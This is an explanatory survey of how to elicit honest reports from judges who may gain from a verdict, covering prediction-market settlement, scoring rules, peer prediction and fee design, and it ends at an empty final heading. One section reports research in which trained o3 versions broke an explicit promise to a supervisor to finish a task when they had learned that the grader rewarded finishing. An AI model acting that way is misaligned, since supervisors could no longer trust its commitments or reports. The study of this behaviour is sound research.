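# Eliciting honest judgements from parties with a stake in the outcome

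## What goes wrong when the judges gain from the verdict?

Information elicitation is a field of economics and computer science that studies how to get honest reports from people who know something others do not. Researchers design rules, mostly about payment, for forecasters, peer reviewers, workers who label images and students who grade one another's essays. A *judge* is any person or AI system whose report helps decide an outcome. Most theorists assume that judges care only about their fee. Getting honest reports is harder when a judge also gains from a particular verdict, and harder still when no outsider can check whether the verdict is right.

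Suppose ten judges must settle a prediction market, where people trade shares whose value depends on how some event turns out. Each judge answers "yes" or "no" to whether the event happened, and each share then pays, in dollars, the fraction of judges who answered "yes". One judge owns 1,000 shares. She has looked into the matter and believes the event did not happen. If she answers "no" and three others answer "yes", her shares pay $0.30 each, or $300 in total. If she answers "yes" instead, they pay $0.40 each, or $400. Lying earns her an extra $100 whatever the other nine answer, because her answer always changes the payout by $0.10 per share.

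Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, proposed a market that pays this way, and they chose the fraction partly to keep the temptation small. A more familiar rule would pay $1 a share if a majority answers "yes" and nothing otherwise. Suppose a majority means six votes, and five of the other nine judges answer "yes". The shareholder's vote then decides the outcome, and a false "yes" earns her $1,000. Any all-or-nothing rule has a tipping point like this, because if ten "yes" reports are flipped to "no" one at a time, one of the flips must take the share from $1 to $0.

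Under the majority rule, a shareholder's false vote earns her $1,000 if it decides the verdict and nothing otherwise. If she puts her chance of casting the deciding vote at one in ten, she expects to gain $100 from lying under either rule. But if she has talked to the other judges, or can watch their votes come in, she can lie only when it earns her the $1,000.

A judge's *stake* is what she gains or loses outside the judging rules, depending on the verdict. (Writers on cryptocurrency often use "stake" for money that a participant locks up and may forfeit, which is more clearly called a *deposit*.) A stake can favour either verdict, because traders can also sell shares they do not own, and a judge who has done so gains from a false "no". Freeman and colleagues assume an anonymous market, in which nobody can tell which trades came from judges, so a ban on trading by judges could not be enforced.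 They instead calculate how large a payment for honest reporting would have to be to outweigh the $100 stake.

### How a prediction market pays

The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress* (2026) describes prediction markets as exchanges where people trade event contracts on whether something will happen, at a price that balances buying and selling. On Polymarket, a blockchain-based market, each winning share redeems for $1 and each losing share becomes worthless. Someone who buys a "yes" share for $0.54 makes $0.46 if the event happens and loses $0.54 if it does not. Ignoring fees, the purchase is worthwhile only if the buyer thinks the event is more than 54% likely, so people read the price as a rough probability.

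Some shares pay on a sliding scale instead. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a review of prediction markets on blockchains, give the example of a share in a candidate's popular vote, which pays $0.498 if the candidate wins 49.8% of it. The ten-judge market also pays on a sliding scale, but the judges' own vote sets the payout, so the price reflects how traders expect the judges to vote. A trader who is certain that the event happened, but expects two of the ten judges to get it wrong, should pay no more than $0.80.

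Rahman and colleagues explain that every dollar a winning trader collects comes from a losing trader or from a fund that somebody put up before the market opened. The shareholder's $100 gain is therefore a small part of the damage. If traders hold 50,000 shares between them, her one false report shifts $5,000 from one side of the market to the other, and she keeps 2% of it.

### Why nobody simply checks

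A judge's *signal* is what she privately observes or believes about the true answer. The *ground truth* is a correct answer against which somebody could compare her report. A judge is honest if her report matches her signal, so she can be honest and still be wrong. Freeman and colleagues imagine a bet on which candidate leads the polls, where some judges read only partisan news that always puts the same side ahead. A mechanism for eliciting honest reports cannot guarantee more information than the signals contain.

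The shareholder would be easy to catch if the ground truth were available, but establishing it often takes too much work. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) discuss large classes in which students grade each other. Teaching assistants could grade the essays reliably, but they don't have time for all of them, so they check a few. Prediction markets have the same difficulty when anyone can open one on any question, because a trusted official who has to close them all becomes a bottleneck.

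Other questions have no answer that everyone accepts. Rahman and colleagues list a Polymarket bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit, which traders contested after he appeared in a jacket with matching trousers. They also list one on the destruction of an Iranian nuclear site, which presumably had a true answer, but no neutral party could inspect the site.

Some judges know more than anyone in a position to check them. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, points to experts who advise governments. Officials know less than these experts and rarely learn what would have happened under the policy they rejected. Language models present a similar problem. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, note that strong supervision is often unavailable for difficult tasks and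 that models exploit weaker supervision.

Checking a report against the outcome can also fail because of timing, even when the truth will eventually come out. The outcome of a forecast about the next century comes too late to be used to pay the forecaster. In Lehmann's example, a manager asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and will pay her for accuracy once the quarter is over. A bankrupt firm can't pay her, so she earns money only if the firm survives. Her best report is therefore a risk of zero, whatever she believes.

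### Scoring a report against the truth

When ground truth arrives in time, economists have a good, decades-old tool called a *scoring rule*, a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on her forecast and the event that then occurs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as *proper* if a forecaster can never raise her expected score by reporting something other than her true belief, and as *strictly proper* if every other report lowers it.

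Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through an analyst who must report the probability r that a project will succeed. Let x be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The investor pays

100 × [1 − (r − x)²].

Suppose the analyst believes the probability of success is 0.75. If she reports 0.75, she gets 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, so she expects 81.25 on average. If she hedges and reports 0.5, she gets 75 either way, which is 6.25 less than she expects from reporting honestly. In general, if she believes q but reports r, she expects to lose 100 × (r − q)² compared with reporting q, so the loss is small for a slight misreport and grows quickly for larger ones.

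The calculation assumes that she cares only about the average. An analyst who is cautious enough will prefer the certain 75 to a gamble that might pay 43.75. Liu and Saona show how to adjust the formula for her if the investor knows how cautious she is. The calculation also assumes that she has no stake. If the payments are in dollars and a report of 0.5 would bring her $10 from somebody else, she will give up the $6.25 to get it.

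A proper scoring rule stays proper even if the payer checks each judgement with only some fixed probability. Lehmann suggests asking experts which of ten studies will replicate and then repeating just one of them. But the incentive to be honest shrinks in proportion to the chance of a check. If that chance is one in ten, hedging costs the analyst about 0.63 on average instead of 6.25, unless the investor multiplies the payments by ten.

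With no check at all, x is missing and nobody can work out the payment. If x is instead set to whatever most of the ten judges say, a judge maximises her score by forecasting the other judges, and the event matters only as far as it helps her forecast them. The shareholder's report also helps to determine the value of x against which it is scored.

When judges are paid by comparing their reports with ground truth, honesty can be a judge's best strategy whatever the others do. When a judge's pay depends on other people's reports, designers usually aim for a weaker goal, a *truthful equilibrium*, in which no judge gains by lying as long as the others are honest. A judge who expects the others to lie may have good reason to lie too. Without a payment for honesty, the ten-judge market does not meet even this weaker standard, because the shareholder still gains $100 by lying when the other nine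 judges are honest.

### Not looking, guessing and lying for gain

Three different kinds of judge can give a false or worthless report, and a payment that corrects one kind may not affect the others.

Some judges give a verdict without doing the work, though they may have no wish to deceive anybody. Gao and colleagues describe students who grade an essay after glancing at its length, formatting and grammar, and restaurant reviewers who judge the decor without eating. The scoring rule above shows how this can happen even with honest reporting. Suppose the analyst starts at 0.5, and research would move her to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chance. Research raises her expected payment by 6.25, from 75 to 81.25. If she values the time and trouble at 10, she will skip the research and report 0.5, which truthfully states what she knows but is no use to the investor.

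Another judge knows the answer but reports what she thinks others will say. Schemes that pay for agreement, which Lehmann calls disguised guessing games, lead judges to do this almost by design. In Lehmann's example, two players see the same picture and earn a reward if their labels match. One recognises an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because she doubts that her partner will recognise the species. She has no interest in which label the picture gets, and would have written "Iberian lynx" if the scheme had paid her for it.

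The shareholder may have investigated more thoroughly than anyone, since she needs to know whether she has to lie, and she may have an excellent idea of how the others will vote. Neither paying her for her time nor removing the reward for agreement changes her $100 incentive, which comes from the market.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) separates these burdens of honesty into the effort of giving a rating, the effort of making it accurate, and the benefit a reviewer forgoes by not giving a false one. Much of the field has concentrated on effort and guessing. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) observed that, as far as its authors knew, work on paying judges by comparing their reports had dealt only with judges who have no stake in what the organiser computes from those reports. Lehmann makes the same assumption and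 warns that respondents who care about the final decision behave very differently and need other mechanisms. So a proof that truth-telling is an equilibrium for disinterested judges does not extend to the shareholder without more work.

### AI models with something to gain

Training can give an AI model something that works like a stake in the outcome. In reinforcement learning, a *grader* (usually another program) scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what the grader rewards even where its developers intended something else. If they ask it whether its own work is sound, one answer may bring more reward than the other.

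Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. In a late version, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the other copy. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents made the earlier version more honest, so the relevant measure is the gap between the copies, which grew from 16 points to 78.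 The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned would earn approval, though these were unfinished research versions and the result does not show that every trained model behaves this way.

### Five remedies

*Peer prediction* pays a judge according to how her report relates to other judges' reports, using a formula that makes honesty pay more on average as long as the others are honest. A *deposit* gives a judge or claimant something to lose. For example, whoever proposes a result on Polymarket typically puts up $750 and forfeits all of it if the proposal is wrong. Organisers can also stop a judge's report from affecting her reward, for instance by running a contest in which what a competitor says about her rivals cannot change her own chances of winning. In a *debate*, two parties argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and each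 has a reason to expose the other's false claims. In *final-offer arbitration*, the arbitrator must choose one party's offer unchanged, so a party that makes an extravagant claim risks having the other side's offer chosen.

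## How can judges be paid for honesty when nobody can check the answer?

Suppose none of the ten judges in the prediction market owns shares, so each cares only about her fee. The organiser cannot find out whether the event happened and has only the judges' answers. The obvious scheme is to compare each judge's answer with that of a *peer*, chosen at random from the other nine, and pay her if the two match. *Infochain* (Goel, van Schreven and colleagues, 2019) calls this *output agreement*.

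Output agreement breaks down when one answer is much likelier than the other from the start. Suppose the event had a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, 60% of judges come across the evidence and see "yes". If it did not, 10% see "yes" by mistake. Before looking into the matter, a judge therefore gives her peer a probability of μ = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 of seeing "yes". If she then sees "yes" herself, she thinks the event 60% likely, and the probability for her peer rises to μ₁ = 0.4. If she sees "no", she thinks the event only 10% likely, and the probability falls to μ₀ = 0.15. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

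| | Peer sees "yes" | Peer sees "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees "yes" | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Judge sees "no" | 0.12 | 0.68 |

If her peer is honest, a judge who saw "yes" has a 0.4 chance of matching the peer's answer if she says "yes" and a 0.6 chance if she says "no". She therefore says "no", and so does everybody who really saw "no". The organiser gets ten "no" answers even when most of the judges know that the event happened. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a seller of excellent reputation still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead her to keep quiet.

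Paying for agreement does work if each judge, whatever her own judgement, thinks her peer is more likely to report that judgement than any other. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, call this a strong condition in general but show that it holds for rankings under several standard models. Suppose nobody has reason to favour either of two essays beforehand, and each judge independently picks the better one 70% of the time. A judge who prefers the first essay expects her peer to agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so she has no reason to hide her preference. A longer ranking is a set of such comparisons, and Chen and colleagues pay a judge for each pair that she and her peer put in the same order.

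Judges could still match each other perfectly by ranking everything alphabetically. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty pays best only for judges who cannot coordinate on an outside ordering of the items. Their result also requires that the items look alike in advance, and "yes" and "no" do not look alike when one has a prior probability of 0.2.

### Paying more for the unlikely answer

The *1/prior mechanism* corrects the imbalance by paying more for a match on the rarer answer. In the version that Freeman and colleagues use, a judge receives k(1 − μ) if she and her peer both say "yes", kμ if both say "no", and nothing if they disagree. The constant k sets the size of the payments. With μ = 0.2, a match on "yes" earns 0.8k and a match on "no" earns 0.2k.

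A judge who saw "yes" now expects 0.4 × 0.8k = 0.32k from honesty and 0.6 × 0.2k = 0.12k from lying. A judge who saw "no" expects 0.85 × 0.2k = 0.17k from honesty and 0.15 × 0.8k = 0.12k from lying. Honesty pays more in both cases, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

If a judge thinks her peer will say "yes" with probability p, she expects to earn k(1 − μ)p from saying "yes" and kμ(1 − p) from saying "no". The difference is k(p − μ), so she should say "yes" exactly when p is above μ. For honesty to be her best choice, p must be above μ after she sees "yes" and below μ after she sees "no", so μ must lie between μ₀ and μ₁. This requirement is mild, because it holds whenever seeing "yes" makes a judge think others are more likely to see it too.

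The organiser has to know μ. Freeman and colleagues take it from the market's closing price, since a close at $0.20 suggests that traders expect 20% of judges to answer "yes". The price does not have to be exact, because any number between μ₀ and μ₁ would keep judges honest. (For judges with a stake, Freeman and colleagues use the midpoint of μ₀ and μ₁.) But if the market closed at $0.12, a judge who saw "no" would still give her peer a 0.15 chance of saying "yes", so she would gain 0.03k by lying.

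A larger problem is that the judges can earn more by ignoring the evidence. If all ten always say "yes", every pair matches and each judge earns 0.8k. Honest judges earn 0.32k in the 20% of cases where they see "yes" and 0.17k in the rest, for an average of 0.2k. Once everyone always says "yes", no judge gains by being the only one to say "no", because that answer would match nobody's and earn nothing.

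An arrangement like this is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which the judges' reports ignore their signals and no judge gains by deviating alone. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes two earlier results that show why the problem is hard to avoid. Waggoner and Chen proved that schemes of this kind always have some uninformative equilibrium. Jurca and Faltings proved that when two judges report only their answers to one yes/no question, any scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Experiments are needed to show whether people reach such equilibria in practice.

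### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues named *peer prediction* in a 2005 *Management Science* paper. Their method uses a scoring rule but replaces the outcome with another judge's report. Each judge reports only what she saw. The organiser works out what an honest judge who saw that would forecast about the other judge's report, and pays her according to how accurate the forecast is.

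The rule used to pay the investor's analyst, 100 × [1 − (r − x)²], works here too, with x now 1 if the peer says "yes" and 0 if the peer says "no". The organiser sets r to 0.4 if the judge reports "yes" and to 0.15 if she reports "no". A judge who saw "yes" expects 76 from honesty and 69.75 from lying, and a judge who saw "no" expects 87.25 from honesty and 81 from lying.

Lying costs 6.25 in both cases, which is 100 × (μ₁ − μ₀)². Freeman and colleagues call μ₁ − μ₀, which is 0.25 here, the *update strength*, δ. It measures how much a judge can infer about her peer's signal from her own. They expect it to be close to 1 for a question like who won a basketball final, because anyone who looks up the result expects others to find the same one. It should be much lower for whether a presidential candidate lied in a debate. If δ were 0.05, the judge would lose only 0.25 by lying, unless the organiser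 multiplied the payments.

Miller and colleagues prove that any strictly proper scoring rule works if different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer. In their example, which uses a logarithmic rule, a buyer has had a bad experience with a product but still thinks the next buyer is 54% likely to have a good one. Her expected score is −0.69 if she reports the bad experience and −0.75 if she reports a good one. The organiser can add a constant to make the score positive and scale it up to compensate for the effort of forming an opinion, without changing which answer is best.

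The judge does not have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the organiser's calculation. Miller and colleagues assume that all the judges start from the same beliefs and that the organiser knows them. Suppose he overestimates how common "yes" signals are, and sets r to 0.7 for a "yes" report and 0.35 for a "no" report. A judge who saw "yes" believes the right forecast is 0.4. Relative to that forecast, she loses 9 points if she truthfully reports "yes" and 0.25 if she lies and reports "no".

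The method also has a profitable uninformative equilibrium. If all the judges always say "no", each earns 97.75, while honesty averages 85.

### Asking judges to predict one another

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, which he published in *Science* in 2004, removes the organiser's need to know the judges' beliefs. Each judge gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the judges will give each answer. Write x(yes) and x(no) for the actual shares, g(yes) and g(no) for the geometric means of everybody's predictions, and p(yes) and p(no) for the judge's own predictions. If her answer is a, her score is

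ln[x(a) / g(a)] + α × {x(yes) ln[p(yes) / x(yes)] + x(no) ln[p(no) / x(no)]}

where α is a positive weight chosen by the organiser. The part after α rewards accurate prediction. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and a judge maximises her expected score by predicting what she really believes.

The first part rewards answers that are more common than the judges predicted. In the running example, judges who saw "yes" predict that 40% will say "yes", and those who saw "no" predict 15%. If the event happened, 60% of a large group say "yes" while the average prediction is about 27%, so each judge who says "yes" earns ln(0.6/0.27), or about 0.80. If it did not happen, only 10% say "yes" while the average prediction is about 17%, so each judge who says "yes" loses 0.50.

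A judge who saw "yes" thinks the first case is 60% likely. She expects 0.28 from answering "yes" and −0.29 from answering "no". A judge who saw "no" expects 0.03 from honesty and −0.37 from lying. The reward depends on the fact that most judges have not seen a rare signal and so will underestimate how common it is, which every judge who has seen one can work out.

If everybody answers "yes" and predicts that everybody will, both parts of the score are zero. Honest judges average about 0.08 on the first part and lose 0.08α on the second, so they score higher on average when α is below 1. *Bayesian truth serum*, a page from Prelec's laboratory at MIT, describes applications to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting.

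The scheme needs many judges. The calculation assumes that one judge's answer cannot affect the shares, but in a panel of ten it moves a share by ten percentage points. Kong (2019) points out in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* that Prelec's theorem assumes an unlimited number of respondents. Later versions work with fewer people but still require predictions, and Shnayder and colleagues doubt that asking for them is practical because people reason badly about probabilities. Although the organiser no longer has to know the judges' starting beliefs, the theory still assumes that all the judges have the same ones.

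### Comparing answers across several questions

If the judges answer several similar questions, the organiser can estimate how often they would agree by chance and adjust their pay for it. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed such a payment in 2013, and Shnayder and colleagues simplified the proof and extended it. The organiser secretly picks one question that both judges answered and pays 1 if their answers match. He then compares the first judge's answer to a second question with the second judge's answer to a third, and subtracts 1 if those match.

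In the running example, honest judges agree on the same question with probability 0.08 + 0.68 = 0.76. On two different questions their signals are unrelated, so they agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Honesty therefore pays 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08 on average. Judges who always say "yes" agree every time, whether the questions are the same or different, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Always saying "no" or answering at random also pays 0 on average.

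The subtraction also removes the incentive to give the more common answer regardless of what a judge saw. If she saw "yes", answering "yes" will match her peer's answer to the same question with probability 0.4 and the peer's answer to an unrelated question with probability 0.2. For "no", those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. She therefore expects to gain 0.2 by answering honestly and lose 0.2 by lying.

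Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, write the payment for N questions as a single formula:

(share of questions on which the two judges agree) − (share of pairs of different questions on which their answers match).

The second share is calculated over all N(N − 1) ways of pairing one judge's answer with the other's answer to a different question. If one judge answers yes, no, no, no and the other answers yes, no, no, yes, they agree on three of the four questions and match in five of the twelve pairings. Each receives 3/4 − 5/12 = 1/3.

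The questions have to look alike in advance, and each judge has to see them in a separately shuffled order, without knowing which ones will count for the bonus. If the organiser mixed easy questions with hard ones, agreement between answers to different questions would no longer measure how often judges agree by chance. The organiser also has to hide each judge's answers until the others have committed to theirs, so that nobody can copy them. The system that Goel and colleagues built does this on a public blockchain by having judges first publish a scrambled version of their answers, then reveal the key once everybody has submitted.

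With more than two possible answers, judges may gain by merging some of them. Suppose students grade essays from one to five. A student who would give a one expects her peer to give a one or a two, so both students earn more if they agree to give a one to every essay they would have graded one or two. The simple payment prevents this only if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for the peer. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this property in 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five.

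Their remedy, the *correlated agreement mechanism*, also counts two different answers as a match if seeing one makes the other more likely. A one and a two would then match, so judges would gain nothing by merging them. They prove that this version is *informed-truthful*, meaning that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and any combination in which somebody ignores her signal pays strictly less. The organiser has to know which answers make each other more likely, or estimate this from a large number of questions.

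Another scheme, the *Peer Truth Serum*, estimates the prior from the reports. As Goel and colleagues describe it, a judge whose answer matches her peer's receives 1/R − 1, where R is the frequency of that answer among everybody else's reports on all the questions. If the answers differ, she loses 1. With many honest reports in the running example, R is 0.2 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no". A judge who saw "yes" expects 0.4/0.2 − 1 = 1 from honesty and 0.6/0.8 − 1 = −0.25 from lying. If everybody says "yes" to everything, R for "yes" rises to 1 and they all earn nothing.

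### Making honesty best whatever the others do

The payments above make honesty a good strategy when peers are honest. Kong's *determinant mechanism* is *dominantly truthful*, which means that honesty maximises a judge's expected payment no matter what strategies the others use. If at least one honest peer has signals that are informative about the judge's own, honesty also pays strictly more than any other strategy except consistently swapping the answers, such as saying "no" for every "yes" and "yes" for every "no".

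For yes/no questions the mechanism needs at least four questions, which the organiser divides into two groups of two or more. In each group he counts how often the two judges both said "yes", how often both said "no", and how often they disagreed in each direction. He then calculates

D = (both "yes") × (both "no") − (first "yes", second "no") × (first "no", second "yes").

This is the determinant of the two-by-two table of counts. The payment is the first group's D times the second group's D, summed over all of the judge's peers.

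Honesty maximizes a judge's expected payment. Suppose she says "yes" with probability a after seeing "yes" and with probability b after seeing "no". Her strategy multiplies the expected value of D in each group by a − b, and therefore her expected payment by (a − b)². Honesty means a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the maximum multiplier of 1. Always saying "yes" makes a and b equal, so the payment averages zero. The peer's strategy affects only the quantity being multiplied, which is never negative on average, so the judge does not have to guess what the peer is doing.

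A judge who swaps every answer also gets a multiplier of 1, so she loses nothing. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, she would earn −0.08 if her peer were honest.

The payment can be very noisy. With two questions in each group, D is zero unless each judge gives one "yes" and one "no". In the running example, an honest judge with one honest peer earns 1 about 1.3% of the time, loses 1 about 0.6% of the time, and otherwise gets nothing. Her average is 0.0064, so to pay her $1 on average, an organiser would have to set the prize and the penalty at about $156. More questions reduce the noise. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) reduces it further by averaging over all the ways of dividing the questions into groups, without changing the expected payment.

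Kong assumes that the questions look alike in advance, that the judges do not communicate, and that each judge applies the same reporting rule to every question. The last assumption is doubtful when a judge can read the whole batch before answering. For instance, a conference reviewer might hesitate to reject every paper she is given.

Frongillo (2026) drops this assumption in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*. Even a judge who plans her answers across the whole batch can't do better than honesty if the others treat each question separately, so honesty remains an equilibrium. But it is no longer best against every strategy. Frongillo gives an example with two judges who always see the same signal, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. If they answer four questions honestly, each earns 1/4 on average. If they both ignore the questions and answer yes, no, yes, no, each earns 1 every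 time. With the signals in the running example, this pattern would also pay 1, compared with 0.0064 for honesty.

Frongillo also mentions a limit from related work in 2026. The mechanism is generally not truthful if judges must round finely graded opinions to a few permitted answers. A judge who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure may both have to say "yes", but they hold different beliefs about what their peers saw.

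### How many questions such a payment needs

Aznag and colleagues asked whether a better formula could work with fewer than four questions. They considered payments that average zero when the judges' reports are unrelated, and that no judge can raise by distorting her signals in the same way on every question. If the number of questions is fixed at three or fewer, any such payment averages zero whether or not the reports are related.

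For yes/no questions, the expected payment from N questions is a polynomial of degree at most N in the table's four probabilities. It can never be negative, and it must be zero whenever the reports are unrelated, which is when the table's determinant is zero. Any such polynomial must be divisible by the determinant squared, which already has degree four. So with four or five questions, Kong's measure is the only possibility apart from a change of scale. With six, other measures are also possible.

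The Dasgupta–Ghosh payment needs only three questions because it relies on a positive correlation between the judges' signals. If two judges had opposite tastes, it would penalise them for honesty. Aznag and colleagues' result applies when the organiser wants a guarantee that holds however the signals are related. They also found that the organiser can use fewer than three questions on average by varying the number at random, though he will occasionally need many more.

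Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, showed that for longer answer lists, with n possible answers, 2n questions are necessary and sufficient. Judges who give ratings from one to five therefore need ten questions. If one judge rates films from one to five and the other says only "good" or "bad", no fixed number of questions is enough. Any payment rule that meets the conditions must pay the judge with five options zero on average, whatever she does. An organiser who wants these guarantees should therefore give all the judges the same answer list.

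All these calculations concern average payments. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that earlier guarantees assume a judge values each extra point equally. A student who grades essays may care only about her letter grade, and might accept a lower average score for a better chance of getting an A. The paper proposes a stronger standard, under which honesty gives a judge at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as lying does. Chen and colleagues' payment for rankings meets this standard under their assumptions, so it also works for cautious judges.

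### Errors and cues that all the judges share

None of these formulas can distinguish agreement about the truth from agreement about something else. Suppose two students each grade a batch of essays, half of which deserve to pass. If they read carefully, each gets 80% of the grades right. Their grades then match 68% of the time on the same essay and 50% of the time on different essays, so the Dasgupta–Ghosh mechanism pays each student the difference, 0.18. Now suppose that half the essays are long, and that both students pass the long ones and fail the short ones without reading any. Their grades always match on the same essay and still match half the time on different essays, so each student earns 0.5. The determinant mechanism would pay them nearly eight times as much as it pays careful readers.

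This does not contradict the theorems, which compare honesty only with strategies that use the judge's intended signal. Length is a second signal that takes less effort to observe and is easier to agree on. A student who expects the others to read carefully may still do best to read, if reading predicts the grades they give better than length does and the extra pay makes up for her effort. But all the students would earn more by switching to length together. They could also use a cue unrelated to quality, such as Kong's example of the first letter of each question. Gao and colleagues raised this objection in 2016 and suggested checking a random fraction of the reports against ground truth, which requires somebody who can do the checking.

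Shared errors are harder to deal with because they can mislead honest judges. Suppose that in one world the judges see "yes" because the event happened, and in another they see "yes" because a widely read newspaper wrongly reported that it did. If each combination of signals is as likely in one world as in the other, so is each combination of honest reports. The payments depend only on the reports, so they also have the same probabilities in both worlds, and changing the formula cannot help.

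Kong (2019) proves that, with at least three informative judges, the determinant mechanism gives higher average scores to those whose reports are more closely related to the true answer, even though the organiser never sees that answer. But the proof assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Ten judges who trust the same mistaken newspaper break that assumption, and they may well outscore a judge who has checked the facts herself.

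## How much must a judge with a stake be paid, and can fees cover it?

The shareholder with 1,000 shares in the ten-judge market gains $100 by falsely answering "yes". To keep her honest, the organiser must make that lie cost her at least $100 in judging pay. Freeman and colleagues calculated how large the payments must be and proposed charging traders a fee to fund them.

Their market runs in two stages. In the first, people trade with a *market maker*, a program that always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell, and they pay a fee on each new position. In the second, after trading closes, each judge looks at the evidence and answers "yes" or "no" without seeing the other answers. The organiser pairs her with a random peer and pays her if their answers match.

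The design changes two standard components. Each share pays the fraction of judges who said "yes", so a single judge out of m can change its value by at most 1/m dollars. The judges' pay uses the 1/prior mechanism with a different number in place of the prior.

### Why the prior will not do

Under the plain 1/prior mechanism, honesty pays k(μ₁ − μ) more than lying for a judge who saw "yes", and k(μ − μ₀) more for a judge who saw "no". These two margins can be very unequal. Freeman and colleagues show this with a market on whether the Democratic presidential candidate will lead the polls at the end of the month. One judge in ten reads only conservative news, one in ten reads only liberal news, and the rest read moderate sources. The conservative and liberal sources always put their own side ahead. The market closes at $0.89, which means traders are nearly 99% sure that the Democrat leads,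 since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9875 = 0.89.

Suppose a judge reads in a moderate source that the Democrat is ahead. She expects all the moderate and liberal readers to say "yes", but the conservative readers still won't, so μ₁ is only 0.9. Honesty earns her 0.01k more than lying. If the source had put the Republican ahead, μ₀ would have been about 0.1, and honesty would have earned her 0.79k more.

If this judge has sold 1,000 shares short, she gains $100 from a false "no". The organiser would have to set k at 10,000 for a margin of 0.01k to outweigh that gain.

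Replacing μ with the midpoint c = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 fixes this. A match on "yes" then pays k(1 − c) and a match on "no" pays kc. In the polling example, c is 0.5. The judge earns 0.4k more by answering honestly, whichever answer they saw, so a k of 250 is enough.

### The payment that outweighs a stake

The midpoint lies halfway between μ₀ and μ₁, so the margin for honesty is always half the update strength δ times k, or kδ/2. A judge who holds n shares (a negative number if she has sold short) gains |n|/m by lying in their favour. She has no reason to lie if kδ/2 is at least |n|/m, which means

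k ≥ 2|n| / (mδ).

For 1,000 shares, ten judges and δ = 0.8, this gives k = 2,000/8 = 250. No judge can receive more than k, so Freeman and colleagues bound the total payment at mk, or $2,500.

That is 25 times the $100 temptation. The organiser can't tell who holds shares, so every judge must be paid as if she were the shareholder, which multiplies the total by ten. The remaining factor of 2.5 is 2/δ, which arises because the payment depends on a peer's answer rather than on the truth.

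The bound is loose. With μ₁ = 0.9 and μ₀ = 0.1, a match pays $125, so ten judges can collect at most $1,250 in total. Honest judges match nine times in ten, so together they collect $1,125 on average.

The cost rises quickly when judges expect to disagree, so the questions people argue about most are the most expensive to settle this way. With the update strength of 0.25 from the running example, k is 800 and the bound is $8,000. With δ = 0.05, the bound is $40,000.

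Adding judges does not lower the bound on the total payment. With 100 judges, one false report changes each share's value by only a cent, so the shareholder's gain from making one falls to $10 and k falls to 25. But there are now 100 judges to pay, so the bound is still $2,500. In the formula, m cancels out, leaving 2|n|/δ.

### How a fee limits the number of shares

A judge with an unlimited holding would need an unlimited payment, so the organiser needs a limit on n. Freeman and colleagues assume that no judge risks more than a budget of B dollars in the market. The budget alone does not limit how many shares she can hold, because $1,000 buys a million shares at a tenth of a cent each. The trading fee keeps prices from falling that low.

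A trader pays a fee of fp to buy a share at price p, or f(1 − p) to sell one short at that price. Either way, the fee is a fixed fraction f of the most the trader can lose, and closing an existing position is free.

With a fee of f = 5%, a trader who sells short at $0.03 collects 3 cents and pays a fee of 4.85 cents, so she loses money even if the event does not happen. Short selling therefore stops where the price p equals the fee, at p = f/(1 + f), or about $0.048. A buyer at $0.96 pays $1.008 including the fee for a share that pays at most $1, so buying stops at p = 1/(1 + f), or about $0.952.

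A budget of B can therefore buy at most B(1 + f)/f shares, which is 21 shares per dollar at a 5% fee. The same limit applies to short sales, by symmetry. A fee on winnings alone would also raise money, but it would let prices reach zero or $1, so it would not limit anyone's holding. The drawback of the limit is that the market can no longer show a probability above 95% or below 5%.

### When the fee covers the bill

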